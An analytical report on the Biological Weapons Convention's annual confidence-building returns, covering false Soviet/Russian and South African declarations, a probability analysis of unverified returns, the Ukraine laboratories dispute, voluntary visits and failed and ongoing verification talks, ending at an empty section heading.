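Russian teams visited three American sites in February 1994 and a British company, Evans Medical, in March. Two of the American sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which feared for its commercial secrets and let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The Russians suspected that Evans Medical made anthrax. The company had in fact packaged an anthrax vaccine for British troops during the Gulf War, and Kelly reports that it showed this without difficulty. The visit cleared up an honest ambiguity, as members had hoped the annual forms would do.

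The process broke down because Russia would not open the military sites. At a London meeting in April 1994, the United States and the United Kingdom gave confidential accounts of their former weapons programs. Russia gave nothing in return there, and its presentation in Moscow that October fell well short of what the other two expected. The three governments also argued over time limits and over access to sites in other countries. The process ended with a letter from the Russian foreign minister to his American counterpart in April 1996, which went unanswered. Russia's refusals were the main cause of the failure, but Kelly also blames a lack of collective resolve at a time when the United States and the United Kingdom had other issues with Russia that seemed easier to settle.

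Kelly was an official of one of the accusing governments, and the visit reports were still classified when he wrote, so outsiders could not compare his account with them, but other evidence supports its main points. According to a paper from the National Defense University in Washington, information about the program has come both from defectors and from former Biopreparat scientists who stayed in Russia. The scientists who stayed had less reason to please a Western government. The paper adds that all the program's documents remain classified, and that the military officers who ran it have only denied that it existed or that it was offensive.

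Much less is known about what happened after 1992. The visits led to the dismantling of some equipment at Obolensk. Some other sites changed their use, though perhaps for economic reasons. Kelly concluded in 2002 that the program might have continued or might have ended completely.

Russia now maintains that it has no stockpile of biological weapons and does no illegal development or production, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. After one of the US reports accusing Russia of an offensive program, its foreign ministry professed "strict adherence" to the Convention, according to RFE/RL. Russia would make the same statements whether the program had ended in 1992 or continued at the military sites.

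### South Africa's returns

South Africa joined the BWC in 1975 and began a secret chemical and biological warfare program, Project Coast, in 1981. Gould and Folb's study for UNIDIR, *Project Coast* (2002), draws on trial testimony, interviews and the program's own papers, and concludes that the program violated the Convention. Its chemical and biological agents were mainly for assassination and crowd control rather than battlefield use. The biological work took place at Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, a military front company.

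South Africa filed no returns from 1987 to 1992. Other governments would have learned little from this, because most members did not file in those years either. It filed its first return in 1993, the year President F. W. de Klerk ordered the program dismantled, according to NTI's *South Africa Biological Overview*.

On 11 April 1994, just over two weeks before South Africa's first democratic election, the American and British ambassadors told de Klerk that they knew the program's contents and extent and had reservations about the 1993 return. They asked for a technical briefing, confirmation that the program had ended, and a public declaration that it had. They also wanted him to inform Nelson Mandela, who was about to succeed him. Much of their concern was that Libya might obtain the program's secrets, since Wouter Basson, who headed the program, had been traveling there.

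Princeton Lyman, the American ambassador, later recalled telling South African officials that underplaying the project's offensive side in their return would damage the Convention. The officials refused to admit that the project had an offensive side, arguing that any offensive use had lacked proper authorization and gone against official policy. But the project's stated purposes, as Gould and Folb summarize them, included developing offensive weapons for operational use.

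The protest shows that two well-informed governments considered the 1993 return misleading, but not exactly which answers they objected to. How much they knew is also uncertain. General Daniel Knobel, the head of South Africa's military medical service, wrote that the two governments' experts had no real information until Basson briefed them over three days. But Knobel had supervised the project, so he had an interest in suggesting that its secrets had been safe.

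De Klerk decided to hold back the 1994 return until the new government took office, and South Africa filed none that year. In January 1995 the two governments approached Mandela's administration and asked for a credible return. In the return that followed, South Africa described a defensive program that ran from 1987 to 1992. Gould and Folb compared this with the project's documents and found several false or missing statements:

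- the documents gave the period as 1983 to 1994;
- serious attention to defense had begun only in 1988;
- the return cited a biological threat to South African forces in Angola, for which they found no evidence;
- it did not mention the work at Roodeplaat, or any research on using biological agents to kill people.

Most of the public learned the details by accident. In January 1997 police arrested Basson on suspicion of dealing Ecstasy, and trunks of project documents then turned up at an associate's home. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses under apartheid, used the documents at a public hearing in 1998. A court acquitted Basson of all charges in 2002.

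Yet South Africa repeated the same account in its returns until at least 2000, two years after the hearing had contradicted it. A democratic government had no obvious reason to protect the reputation of the apartheid army. Officials may have copied the previous year's answers, as several delegations have admitted doing, or they may have feared legal or diplomatic consequences. Nobody had the job of comparing the returns with the hearing and asking for a correction.

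### What an unchecked return proves

A calculation shows how much other governments can learn from a return that nobody checks. A clean return is one that declares only peaceful work. Let q be the probability, before the return arrives, that a state has a hidden weapons program. Suppose honest and cheating states all file clean returns.

If q is 0.2, about 20 of every 100 such states are cheating. All 100 file clean returns, so about 20 of those returns come from cheaters. A reader who put the probability of cheating at 0.2 before reading a state's return should still put it at 0.2 afterward.

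Outside detection, meaning discovery by defectors, satellites or other means apart from the declaration, changes the result. Let d be the probability that it exposes a cheater. If d is 0.5, it exposes 10 of the 20 cheaters, leaving 10 cheaters among the 90 states with clean returns and no exposure. The probability for each of those states is then 10 in 90, or 0.11. In general, a clean, unexposed return lowers q to

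q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

The numerator is the share of states that cheat and escape exposure, and the denominator is the share of all states that are not exposed. The table shows the result for three starting values of q.

| Starting probability q | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.13 |

Under these assumptions, the whole reduction comes from the lack of exposure. A government that watched the same states with the same satellites and informants but received no returns would reach the same figures.

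The starting value is a matter of judgment. The Soviet return was one of the 17 that the BWC Implementation Support Unit counts for 1987, so at least 6 percent of that year's returns came from a state with a hidden program. But a government would start from a lower figure for Norway than for a rival with a history of cheating.

The assumption that every cheater files is the easiest to question, because some may prefer to stay silent, as South Africa did until 1993. If all honest states filed and half the cheaters did not, a clean return would lower q from 0.2 to 0.11 even without outside detection. Silence would then prove cheating, but in practice many honest states do not file, so silence is weak evidence.

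A clean return can even raise q, the probability that a state is cheating. Suppose only 60 percent of honest states file, roughly the overall rate in 2024, while every cheater files to avoid attracting attention. A clean return would then raise q from 0.2 to 0.29. This is not a good reason to suspect states that file, because a sensible reader would compare a large military power with other large military powers. Nearly all of those file every year, so whether one of them has filed is almost no evidence of whether it is cheating.

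A false return can also increase the chance of exposure, d, by giving investigators a specific statement to disprove. A state that has described a laboratory must keep its story consistent every year, and a defector or a leaked budget may contradict it. If filing raised d from 0.5 to 0.6, a clean, unexposed return would lower q from 0.2 to 0.09 instead of 0.11. This benefit is small and depends on how specific the answers are.

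The two cases give this argument mixed support. South Africa's 1993 return gave the American and British ambassadors a reason to raise the program, and they could ask for a correction without publishing their intelligence. In the Soviet case, investigators relied on Pasechnik's account, and Kelly does not mention that any contradiction in a return helped them.

The formula also assumes that outside detection never wrongly accuses an honest state. American intelligence made such a mistake in the late 1990s, when it concluded that an underground site at Kumchang-ni in North Korea was nuclear-related. Leon Sigal, in the same yearbook as Kelly, writes that inspectors visited twice and found nothing amiss. If q is 0.2, and detection exposes half of all cheaters but wrongly accuses a tenth of honest states, an accused state has only a 56 percent chance of being guilty. Governments would then need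 further evidence before treating an accusation as settled.

Evidence that a return is false must also reach the states that read it. If a foreign intelligence service knows about a program but keeps quiet, most BWC members still don't know about it. Gould and Folb found that American intelligence agencies had access to knowledge of Project Coast, yet the US government did not question the program at the time. Gould and Folb could not tell whether this was tacit support or a failure to pass the information on.

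The hardest number to estimate is d. Counting known cases would make detection look certain, because programs that nobody discovered are left out of the count. How long the known programs lasted is a slightly better guide. The Soviet program continued for more than 14 years after the treaty took effect before Pasechnik defected, and Project Coast was about 13 years old when the ambassadors protested.

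Two cases can't establish a rate, but they fit a low yearly chance of exposure better than a high one. With a 5 percent chance each year, a program would have about even odds of staying hidden for 14 years. One more year with a clean return and no exposure would then lower q only from 0.20 to 0.19. These reductions would add up over many years if the chance of exposure stayed the same, but a state that has kept a secret for a decade is probably better than average at keeping it.

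## How returns are read, challenged and used

A false or incomplete return causes no trouble for the government that filed it unless someone compares it with other information. Any member government can do that, because members can open all of the more than 2,300 returns in the support unit's online archive, which goes back to 1987. But few officials seem to read other countries' returns regularly. In 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of violating the BWC, it cited American returns, but only to complain about what they left out.

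### Public and restricted returns

In August 2025, 65 percent of returns were restricted to other members, slightly above the usual share of about 60 percent, according to the United Nations transcript. Officials need an account on the support unit's platform to read a restricted return. By that month, more than 440 people from 126 states had accounts, while 63 members, a third of the total, had no registered reader.

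The security argument for restricting a return is that it makes information harder to get for anyone who wants to steal a dangerous strain or attack a laboratory. A facility sheet gives the laboratory's address, the organisms it studies and the number of people who work there, all of which could help such a person.

Restricting a return does little to keep its information from rival governments, which can still read it. Some interviewees in the study by Shearer and colleagues also doubted the need for secrecy, because states routinely disclose similar or more sensitive information elsewhere. Their examples included reports to the UN Security Council on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, and international evaluations of how well countries can handle health emergencies.

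Some governments may have restricted their returns years ago and never reconsidered, and several interviewees thought that some did not know their returns were restricted. Multiple delegations suggested that a state could restrict only parts of its return. It could then publish its laws, its funding and the general purpose of its program, and share the list of organisms at each site only with other members. That would address most of the security concern and let outside researchers, who have more time for this work than most governments, read much more.

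Language is another obstacle, because a state may file in any of the six official UN languages, though most use English. Shearer and colleagues report an estimate that human translation of all the returns would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the BWC's annual budget. The platform that opened in March 2024 offers machine translation, but the support unit said when it announced the feature that it would work only for public returns, because it relies on outside software. So a government that wants to read a restricted return in Russian or Arabic must find its own translator. Interviewees also warned against relying on unofficial translations, because a small change in wording could affect whether an activity seems to comply with the treaty.

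The support unit has no mandate to analyze returns, but in August 2025 several delegations wanted it to compile factual information from them. Iran said that the compilation should not include published information from outside the returns. That would rule out the comparisons most likely to reveal an omission.

### Who reads them

In the survey at the late-2024 workshop, about 60 national contact points also said whether they looked at other countries' returns.

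| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 29% |
| Hardly ever | 30% |
| Sometimes | 34% |
| Regularly | 7% |

Seven percent of 60 is about four people. Feakes told members that the group was not necessarily representative. The poll could overstate or understate how much governments read returns. Officials who travel to Geneva for a workshop are probably more interested in the forms than those who stay at home. But a contact point's main job is to compile the country's own return, and a contact point in the health ministry may not know whether an intelligence agency or defense ministry studies foreign ones. The poll is therefore good evidence that the people who write returns seldom read those of other countries, but weaker evidence about governments as a whole.

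In the same poll, 77 percent said it would be useful for members to discuss the returns together. BWC members have no regular meeting to do this. An official who finds something odd in another member's return can raise it privately or begin the formal consultation procedure, which many would consider excessive for a question about a floor plan.

### What the interviews found

The fullest account of how people use the returns comes from Shearer and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. They spoke to 53 people from 24 countries in 37 interviews, 23 with delegation members and 14 with independent experts, and promised not to attribute remarks to anyone. They sorted the responses into 73 themes and focused on those that came up in at least ten interviews, plus some that they had judged important in advance or that divided the two groups.

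The study describes the range of opinion but cannot measure how common each view is among BWC members. The researchers invited more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries, and about half of the invitations to delegations went unanswered. Of the 23 delegation interviews, 17 were with states that file regularly. Officials may also have been guarded when speaking to an American organization. The study is therefore likely to make the forms look more useful than governments that ignore them would consider them to be.

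Interviewees generally thought the exchange served its purpose to some extent. They valued information on laboratories and programs because it could reduce uncertainty about what another state was doing. Several found the material on legislation useful because it showed how seriously a government took its obligations. Officials from poorer countries were more interested in finding partners for research and training, so returns serve them partly as a directory of who does what.

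The delegations' distrust centered on the accuracy of the returns and the lack of a formal way to check an entry or ask the state about it. Without one, they could not tell a mistake from a deception. A few said they had raised questions bilaterally. Others wanted a friendly follow-up process, less official than consultation under Article V, but worried that states might see it as an audit and stop filing.

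Interviewees also thought the forms were out of date. Scientists can now do some of the work that once required large-scale production in a small laboratory, so staff numbers and floor area are poorer guides to what a site could do. Much high-risk research takes place below maximum containment. Disease reports and scientific papers now appear online long before the next return is due.

Even well-resourced governments cannot study every return, so some read those of neighbors, partners with similar programs, or states they already suspect. Others look only at one form, such as the one on past weapons programs. This is a sensible use of time, but it means a return is most likely to get close attention when the reader is already suspicious. A state that nobody suspects could leave out a laboratory for years without anyone asking about it.

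Belarus was suspicious of Biocity, a large biotechnology park in neighboring Lithuania with laboratories of at least biosafety level 3. In August 2025, its delegate asked for more information about the park and hoped that Lithuania would provide it through the CBMs. But Form A requires details of such laboratories only if they belong to a biodefense program, so Lithuania could file a complete and accurate return without answering Belarus's question.

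### The laboratories in Ukraine

The largest dispute of this kind concerned American support for laboratories in Ukraine. The support grew out of Cooperative Threat Reduction, a US effort to secure weapons, materials and expertise left over from the Soviet Union. In 2005 the US Defense Department and Ukraine's health ministry agreed to work together to keep dangerous pathogens, and the skills to use them, away from anyone who might make weapons. 9News, a Denver television station, reported that the department put its support at about $200 million since 2005, for 46 "laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites". The department said that Ukraine owned and operated the laboratories.

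CRS, the research service of the US Congress, noted in March 2022 that the work had been publicly documented on the American embassy's website, in annual budget requests and in congressional hearings. But Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, describes a low-level Russian campaign against it that had run for a decade before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The campaign escalated shortly after the invasion.

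The annual forms came into the dispute early. In a joint statement three weeks before the invasion, the presidents of Russia and China called on the United States and its allies to report properly on their military biological activities at home and overseas. In June, the general in charge of Russia's chemical and biological defense troops asked why the United States and Ukraine had not mentioned their cooperation in their BWC reports, according to TASS's *Russian Defense Ministry sees as insufficient US explanations on biolabs in Ukraine* (2022).

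Russia made the argument formally that September in *Questions to the United States regarding compliance with the obligations* (2022). It said that American returns lack data on programs outside US territory and on the money spent on them. It added that the United States had not properly answered repeated Russian appeals for an explanation, and that this secrecy confirmed Russia's claims.

That conclusion does not follow, because Form A does not clearly cover a laboratory that a state only helps to fund. If the United States believed that Ukraine controlled these laboratories, it would have left them out of its returns whether their work was peaceful or not, so the omission does not show which it was.

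Russia had a better case that the forms left a gap. It pointed out in its paper that the 2005 agreement gave Pentagon representatives the right to take part in all aspects of the work, and treated information about the work as sensitive by default. That right is less than control, but a neighbor could reasonably want to know about military-funded research on dangerous pathogens near its border.

The American side also pointed to the returns. *Kings statement* (2022), a diplomatic statement from April 2022, said that Ukraine, the United States and other supporting states declared their activities every year in their CBMs and voluntarily made the information public. This does not necessarily contradict Russia's complaint, because Ukraine could have declared a laboratory it ran while the United States left out what it had spent there.

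The United States also denied the substance of the charge, stating in the State Department's *The Kremlin's Allegations of Chemical and Biological Weapons Laboratories in Ukraine* that it neither owned nor operated any chemical or biological laboratory in Ukraine.

### The evidence from Odessa

Most of Russia's case rested on other material, including documents it said it had obtained during the invasion. Russia's *Questions to Ukraine regarding compliance with obligations* (2022) relies heavily on a Ukrainian inspection of an anti-plague institute in Odessa. The inspectors counted 654 strains in its national collection: 422 of cholera, 189 of tularemia, 32 of anthrax and 11 of brucellosis. They also criticized the institute for poor records and for keeping many tubes of the same strains without justifying the duplicates. Russia argued that no peaceful purpose could justify such a collection.

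Poor records are a safety problem, but the size of the Odessa collection is weak evidence of a weapons program. The German army's institute in Munich held 2,339 level 3 strains, more than three times the Odessa total. Some of the Odessa material came from a local manufacturer that had used it to make diagnostic and immunological products. Neither Germany nor Ukraine had to include these numbers in its return.

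Russia also asked why the American program studied anthrax and tularemia when Ukraine had more pressing problems with measles and rubella. The answer is largely in the title of the 2005 agreement, which Russia quoted in its own paper. The program was meant to stop the spread of pathogens that could be used in weapons, and measles is unlikely to be used that way.

### Consultation and the Security Council

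Russia asked for a formal consultative meeting on 29 June 2022, after rejecting an American reply to its questions. The meeting was the second of its kind in the treaty's history. At the first, in 1997, Cuba accused the United States of spreading insects to damage Cuban crops, and the outcome was inconclusive.

The 2022 meeting held its main sessions behind closed doors from 5 to 9 September. In *Biological weapon allegations*, Lentzos read the national statements and working papers to see where the 90 participating states stood.

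| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Accused the United States and Ukraine of violating the BWC | 1 (Russia) |
| Supported Russia's use of the procedure and thought there were questions to answer | 8 |
| Rejected the allegations | 42 |
| Supported the treaty and the procedure without taking a side | 12 |
| Took no public position | 25 |
| The two accused states | 2 |

Even the eight, which included China, Belarus, Iran and Syria, did not endorse the charge. Most of the 42 belonged to the European Union or had aligned themselves with its statement. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *FCM final report* (2022) records that the members did not reach consensus on the outcome.

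Each side accused the other of not taking the process seriously. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on the Results of the Consultative meeting* (2022), Russia and seven other states said that questions remained unresolved. The United States complained that Russia had shown a draft of such a statement to selected delegations on the first day, before the American and Ukrainian presentation had begun. If so, neither the presentation nor a fuller return would have changed Russia's conclusion.

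In October Russia took the matter to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Lentzos notes that its 310-page dossier contained the same information BWC members had already seen. Russia proposed that the Council's 15 members form a commission and report by 30 November, which Mexico called unrealistic. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the proposal, three states voted against and ten abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so the proposal would have failed even without a veto. The following year the United States told BWC members that it considered the consultation closed and would not discuss the matter further with Russia.

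### Whether the returns helped

There is little sign that the returns calmed the dispute. Ukraine's supporters could cite them, but an unchecked return mainly persuades those who already trust the state that filed it. States at the meeting largely took positions in line with their existing alliances. Many of those that rejected the charge said that Russia had not produced convincing evidence, a judgment they could have reached without reading the returns.

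The returns gave Russia an extra but minor argument. It takes up one paragraph of a 17-paragraph paper that also covers Ukrainian strain collections, studies of migratory birds and an American patent for a drone that would release infected mosquitoes. Russia had been making its accusations for years and would almost certainly have continued even if the United States had never filed a return.

A complete American entry on Ukraine would have removed the complaint about secrecy, but it might not have helped much, because Russia could have misused the entry. In its questions to Ukraine, Russia claimed that research on dangerous pathogens had taken place in 46 Ukrainian laboratories under American control. The same number appears in the Defense Department's fact sheet, where it covered health facilities and diagnostic sites as well as laboratories. If Russia took the number from there, it used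 a public disclosure to support its accusation.

A fuller return could still have been useful to governments that had not made up their minds. Twenty-five states attended the consultative meeting and took no public position, and another 100 or so members did not attend. An official in one of those countries who heard the allegation in March 2022 could have consulted an existing account of which laboratories the United States supported and why, which would have been more credible than one written in reply to the accusation.

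The formal meeting produced far more information than the returns had. States submitted more than 70 public working papers, while the 1997 meeting left only a procedural report and a letter. Think Global Health suggested that this openness could set a precedent for future consultations. But states submitted these papers only after a war and a formal accusation, and members had created the annual forms hoping to clear up doubts earlier.

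### Russia's proposed form

In December 2022, a month after losing the Security Council vote, Russia proposed a new form on biodefense research "conducted outside the national territory". Its paper, *Proposals to Improve Biological Security and Enhance Confidence-Building Measures* (2022), also proposed adding animal vaccine plants to Form G.

Russia repeated the idea in August 2025, but with a different title. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, the form would now cover "military medical biological activities" in other countries. The new wording seems broader in that it could include an army doctor's malaria study in Kenya, which few people would call biodefense, but narrower in that it would leave out biodefense research abroad that a civilian department paid for.

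Russia's proposal addresses a real gap in Form A. Some of the experts Shearer and colleagues interviewed gave it limited support, but several others thought Russia's motives were political. They feared that the form would make ordinary scientific cooperation look sinister, and that poorer countries would suffer most if foreign partners withdrew to avoid the trouble. One interviewee wanted the information in principle but could not take the proposal seriously, because of its apparent motive and the risk that someone would twist the answers into disinformation.

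These objections are mostly about who made the proposal and when. A form that required every state to list the foreign laboratories it supports, whichever ministry pays and whatever the purpose, would be harder to dismiss as an attack on one country. It would also create more work, mostly for the wealthy states that fund most of this research. The part of the proposal on animal vaccines has better prospects. The United Kingdom, one of Russia's strongest critics, said in August 2025 that it could favor expanding Forms A, E and G.

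### Visits by invitation

Some governments have tried to supplement their returns by letting others visit and observe. In 2011, France proposed peer review, in which officials invite their counterparts from other BWC members to examine how they carry out the treaty. France ran a pilot in Paris in 2013, and the Benelux states (Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) later held their own review. By 2021, 15 members had hosted at least one voluntary transparency activity and 35, fewer than a fifth of the members, had taken part in some way, according to BWPP's *Confidence-building and transparency* (2023).

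Peer reviews often deal with laws, permits and the division of work between ministries, and supporters have left the format loose so that each country can adapt it. The 2016 visit to Munich, at Germany's invitation, was closer to an inspection of a building. The visitors learned several things that were not in the return, such as the size of the strain collection, and could ask about what they saw.

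But the host chose the building and the date, and issued the invitations. A state with something to hide would show a different site, or prepare this one, as Soviet officials did before the visits of January 1991. Unlike the visitors of 1991, most guests at a voluntary visit have no defector's account to guide them. They can notice when what they see contradicts what they have read, but they cannot tell which buildings were left off the tour.

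Several BWC members oppose these visits for that reason, arguing that piecemeal measures create false assurance and distract governments from negotiating formal verification. The first objection is sound, because people tend to trust what they have seen for themselves, so a staged visit could mislead them more than a false form. The second is less convincing, because negotiations on a verification protocol had collapsed ten years before France made its proposal. A government that has hosted foreign experts also knows more about what inspections would cost and which secrets it would need to protect.

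Members remain divided over voluntary measures such as laboratory visits. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Switzerland and Germany wanted the working group's draft text to mention these measures, while others opposed including them.

### What governments learn about themselves

Compiling a return can be useful even if no other government reads it. To fill in the forms properly, someone has to find out which laboratories the state runs, who pays for them and which laws apply. BWPP points out that a government can use this process to check that it knows about all the relevant work under its control. Compiling the return also brings together ministries that share responsibility for the treaty but do not normally discuss it.

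Many delegations told Shearer and colleagues that preparing their returns had helped them understand their own research, find the right person to call at each facility and notice gaps in their laws. The officials were assessing a task they perform every year, so their view may be generous. But the claim is plausible, and these benefits do not depend on whether other states file returns or tell the truth.

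The official who compiles the return relies on other agencies for information. The White House, for example, did not learn of the Pentagon's germ factory through the annual exercise. The official may hear about nearly everything in a small country with a few civilian laboratories, but in a country with large military and intelligence agencies, the official is most likely to miss the projects that most need supervision.

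## Attempts to add checks

BWC members have twice tried to add verified declarations to the treaty. The first attempt began with a technical study in 1992 and collapsed in July 2001, when the United States rejected a nearly finished text. The second began in 2022 and is still under way. Both required consensus, so any single government could block them.

### The expert study

The 1991 conference that extended the forms to biodefense programs also set up a group of government experts to study whether compliance with the treaty could be verified. The group, called VEREX (for "verification experts"), met four times between March 1992 and September 1993 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat. Its task was scientific and technical, and did not include deciding whether verification was politically desirable or drafting an agreement.

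The experts identified 21 possible measures. Governments could carry out some from a distance, such as collecting declarations, following scientific publications, tracking exports and studying satellite images. Others required people or instruments on site to interview staff, identify key equipment, audit records, take samples or monitor a plant continuously. The experts considered how much each measure would reveal, whether it could distinguish banned from permitted work, what it would cost, and how it might affect research and commercial secrets.

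They concluded that no single measure would be reliable alone, but that some combinations could provide useful information. Suppose a state declares a vaccine plant with two large fermenters. A satellite can confirm that the building exists but cannot count the fermenters. A visitor might count four, but would have no reason to question that number without the declaration. The plant's production records may explain the discrepancy. If they do not, samples might show whether the plant has grown an organism that the state did not mention.

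The study weakened the argument that biology was impossible to verify, but it did not show that verification would work reliably. The experts did not estimate how likely any combination of measures was to expose a hidden program. Both supporters and skeptics of a verification agreement could cite the study, because its conclusions supported verification but came with reservations.

In September 1994 a special conference of BWC members considered the results and created the Ad Hoc Group, which was open to every member and could draft a legally binding instrument. Tóth chaired this group too. It began work in 1995 and tried to write a protocol, an additional treaty that BWC members could choose to join.

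### What states would have declared

In early 2001 the draft still contained many competing phrases in brackets, so Tóth circulated his own version, the "composite text", with a proposed compromise on each disputed point. It was about 200 pages long and provided for a new international organization, much like the one that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, with a governing council of member states and a professional staff.

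Under the composite text, each state would have declared its past offensive and defensive programs once. Every year it would also have declared its current biodefense program, its maximum-containment laboratories, some of its level 3 laboratories, certain production plants and some work with listed agents and toxins. Most of this resembles what states are already asked to report under the CBMs. The main differences were that states would have been legally required to make the declarations, and that an organization would have had the staff and authority to ask questions about them.

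Biodefense was one of the hardest subjects to settle. Under the compromise, a state would have summarized its whole program but given details only of facilities that met certain thresholds. It could therefore have legally left some smaller sites out of the detailed declarations, as it can under the "substantial proportion" wording in Form A. The protocol would have narrowed that gap, but a classified project at a minor site might still have appeared only in a general summary.

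### Visits and clarification

The organization would have chosen some declared facilities at random for what the text called transparency visits. A small team would have given about two weeks' notice and stayed for two days. It would have checked whether the declaration matched the site, not investigated an accusation. The prospect of a visit was meant to encourage states to complete their declarations carefully.

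The host would have decided how much access to give, so the team could not have insisted on entering a particular room or taking a sample. A determined cheater might well have concealed a violation during such a visit, especially with two weeks to prepare.

An example with invented numbers shows what random visits could add. Suppose inspectors visit a tenth of all declared sites each year, and a visit to a site that conceals weapons work has a 30 percent chance of exposing it. Visits then have a 3 percent chance each year of exposing a program hidden at a declared site. If defectors, satellites and other outside sources already expose 5 percent of programs a year, adding visits lowers the chance that such a program stays hidden for 14 years from about 49 percent to about 32 percent. Random visits would not help expose a program at an undeclared site, because inspectors would visit only declared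 ones.

Under a separate clarification procedure, another member or the organization could have asked a state for an explanation if its declaration seemed wrong or it appeared to have left out a facility. The state could have replied in writing, held consultations or invited a visit. It could also have refused a visit, and the council could then have considered the matter. The CBMs have no such intermediate step.

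### Investigations and military secrets

The text provided for short-notice investigations of serious accusations. A field investigation would have looked into an alleged use of biological weapons or a suspicious outbreak. A facility investigation, the equivalent of a challenge inspection under other treaties, would have examined a site, declared or not, where a member suspected a breach.

Under the protocol, a facility investigation could have gone ahead only if a majority of the council voted for it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. The protocol's rule gave more protection against malicious requests, but it would also have let a suspected state with enough allies on the council avoid an investigation.

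Military sites would not have been exempt, but they could have used managed access, rules that let a host protect secrets unrelated to the inspectors' question. Staff could have removed sensitive papers, covered equipment, logged off computers, and limited which rooms the team entered or which tests it ran on a sample. In an investigation, a host that refused access to something would have had to make a reasonable effort to answer the team's concern another way, such as by opening a similar room or showing part of a record.

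Managed access works best when the information a site wants to protect is unrelated to what inspectors suspect. A laboratory can cover a radio or hide the name of a commercial customer without preventing inspectors from looking for a weapons plant. Managed access works less well for biodefense, where the secret may be the experiment that worries inspectors, such as a test of a vaccine against a modified strain.

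### The American rejection

On 25 July 2001, two days into what was meant to be the last round of negotiations, Donald Mahley told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the composite text. He said redrafting it would not help because the approach itself was wrong. He argued that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter a state that wanted biological weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

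The argument that visits could miss cheaters is strong. Biological work needs less space and less distinctive equipment than nuclear or chemical weapons production, and many civilian sites could support a small program. A visit to a legitimate laboratory might produce a clean report that other governments would trust too much. Parts of the Soviet program survived several foreign visits, which gave American officials good reason to doubt that two days with limited access would reveal much.

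Supporters replied that this set the wrong standard. They wanted the protocol to make cheating riskier and more expensive, and did not expect it to catch every cheater. MacEachin's argument that inspections would make it harder to hide illegal work inside a legal program supports their view. The calculation above partly supports both sides, because visits raise a cheater's risk at declared sites but leave secret sites to investigations, which somebody must first have grounds to request.

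Critics, including Rosenberg, also pointed out that the United States had helped weaken the text. Its negotiators had argued for narrower biodefense declarations, limited visits and a council vote before any facility investigation. The United States won concessions that made detection less likely, then objected that the protocol would not detect enough. Even so, the remaining text may not have been worth adopting. A government can reasonably ask for protection in each article and still decide that the result achieves too little.

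The American pharmaceutical industry feared that inspectors might carry away trade secrets, such as details of a production process or a valuable strain. Some companies had already hosted foreign inspectors, including Pfizer, which received a Russian team in 1994. Supporters answered that hosts would control access, and that chemical companies already accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a tiny biological sample can contain an entire production strain, which a competitor could grow. The ban on sampling without the host's consent during routine visits addressed most of this concern.

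European governments regretted the decision but did not try to adopt the protocol without the United States. On the last day of the review conference in December 2001, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The proposal caused such a dispute that members suspended the conference for a year. They never formally ended the mandate, and the group has not met since.

### How much biodefense mattered

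The United States gave protecting biodefense as one of its reasons, and this concern appears to have been serious. Mahley's remarks to Congress that July about ambiguous work, and the three secret projects the press revealed about six weeks after the rejection, suggest that some officials had a strong motive to keep inspectors out.

Biodefense was only part of the reason the United States rejected the protocol. If it had been the only problem, the United States could have asked for a wider exemption for classified work, and other governments might have agreed because they wanted the country to take part. Mahley instead ruled out any version of the text. The Bush administration was also skeptical of several other multilateral agreements at the time, and the drug industry had opposed routine visits for years before Bush took office.

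The protocol faced other obstacles besides American opposition. Iran, China and some other countries wanted it to limit export controls on biological equipment and materials, while Western exporters insisted on keeping those controls. Russia had sought definitions and threshold quantities that others thought would weaken the ban. These disputes might have prevented consensus even if Mahley had accepted the composite text.

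Efforts to protect biodefense probably shaped the protocol's contents more than they contributed to its defeat. Over several years, they helped to narrow the declarations and weaken the visits, which left fewer governments willing to insist that the protocol would catch violators. Abandoning the text also required doubts about whether verification could work and a broader dislike of the treaty's approach.

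### The talks since 2022

After the collapse, members spent two decades meeting about laboratory safety, national laws and similar subjects, without negotiating verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, later said its main achievement was breaking a 21-year deadlock, according to the automatic United Nations transcript of his farewell remarks. *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, a US government statement carried by EIN Presswire, called the outcome a step forward, although members had not accepted all US proposals.

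The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) sets out the group's 2022 mandate, which was to work by consensus to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures". The group received 15 days a year from 2023 through 2026. Members added that the new group did not replace the 1994 mandate, so a government that wants to return to the old protocol can still argue that the Ad Hoc Group has the authority to resume work.

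Members hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but did not. An article reproduced on Longterm Wiki reports that a single state undid much of the previous year's progress on the last evening of the December 2024 session. CBW Events reported that a year later, delegates had agreed on about half of the draft report. They added a session in February 2026.

By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed 93.5 percent of the text in formal or informal meetings. The disputed passages are short but important, so the figure overstates how much has been settled. Agreement on the rest is also provisional. Under the usual diplomatic practice, no delegation has to stand by the paragraphs it has accepted unless delegations later accept the whole report.

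Only five working days remain, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Bencini was optimistic but warned that the whole process could collapse without an agreement. CBW Events reports that some delegates have begun to wonder whether another forum, such as the Geneva Protocol of 1925, would be more productive. That treaty covers only the use of weapons, so it might support investigations of alleged attacks but would be a poor basis for peacetime declarations about laboratories.

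### President Trump's proposal

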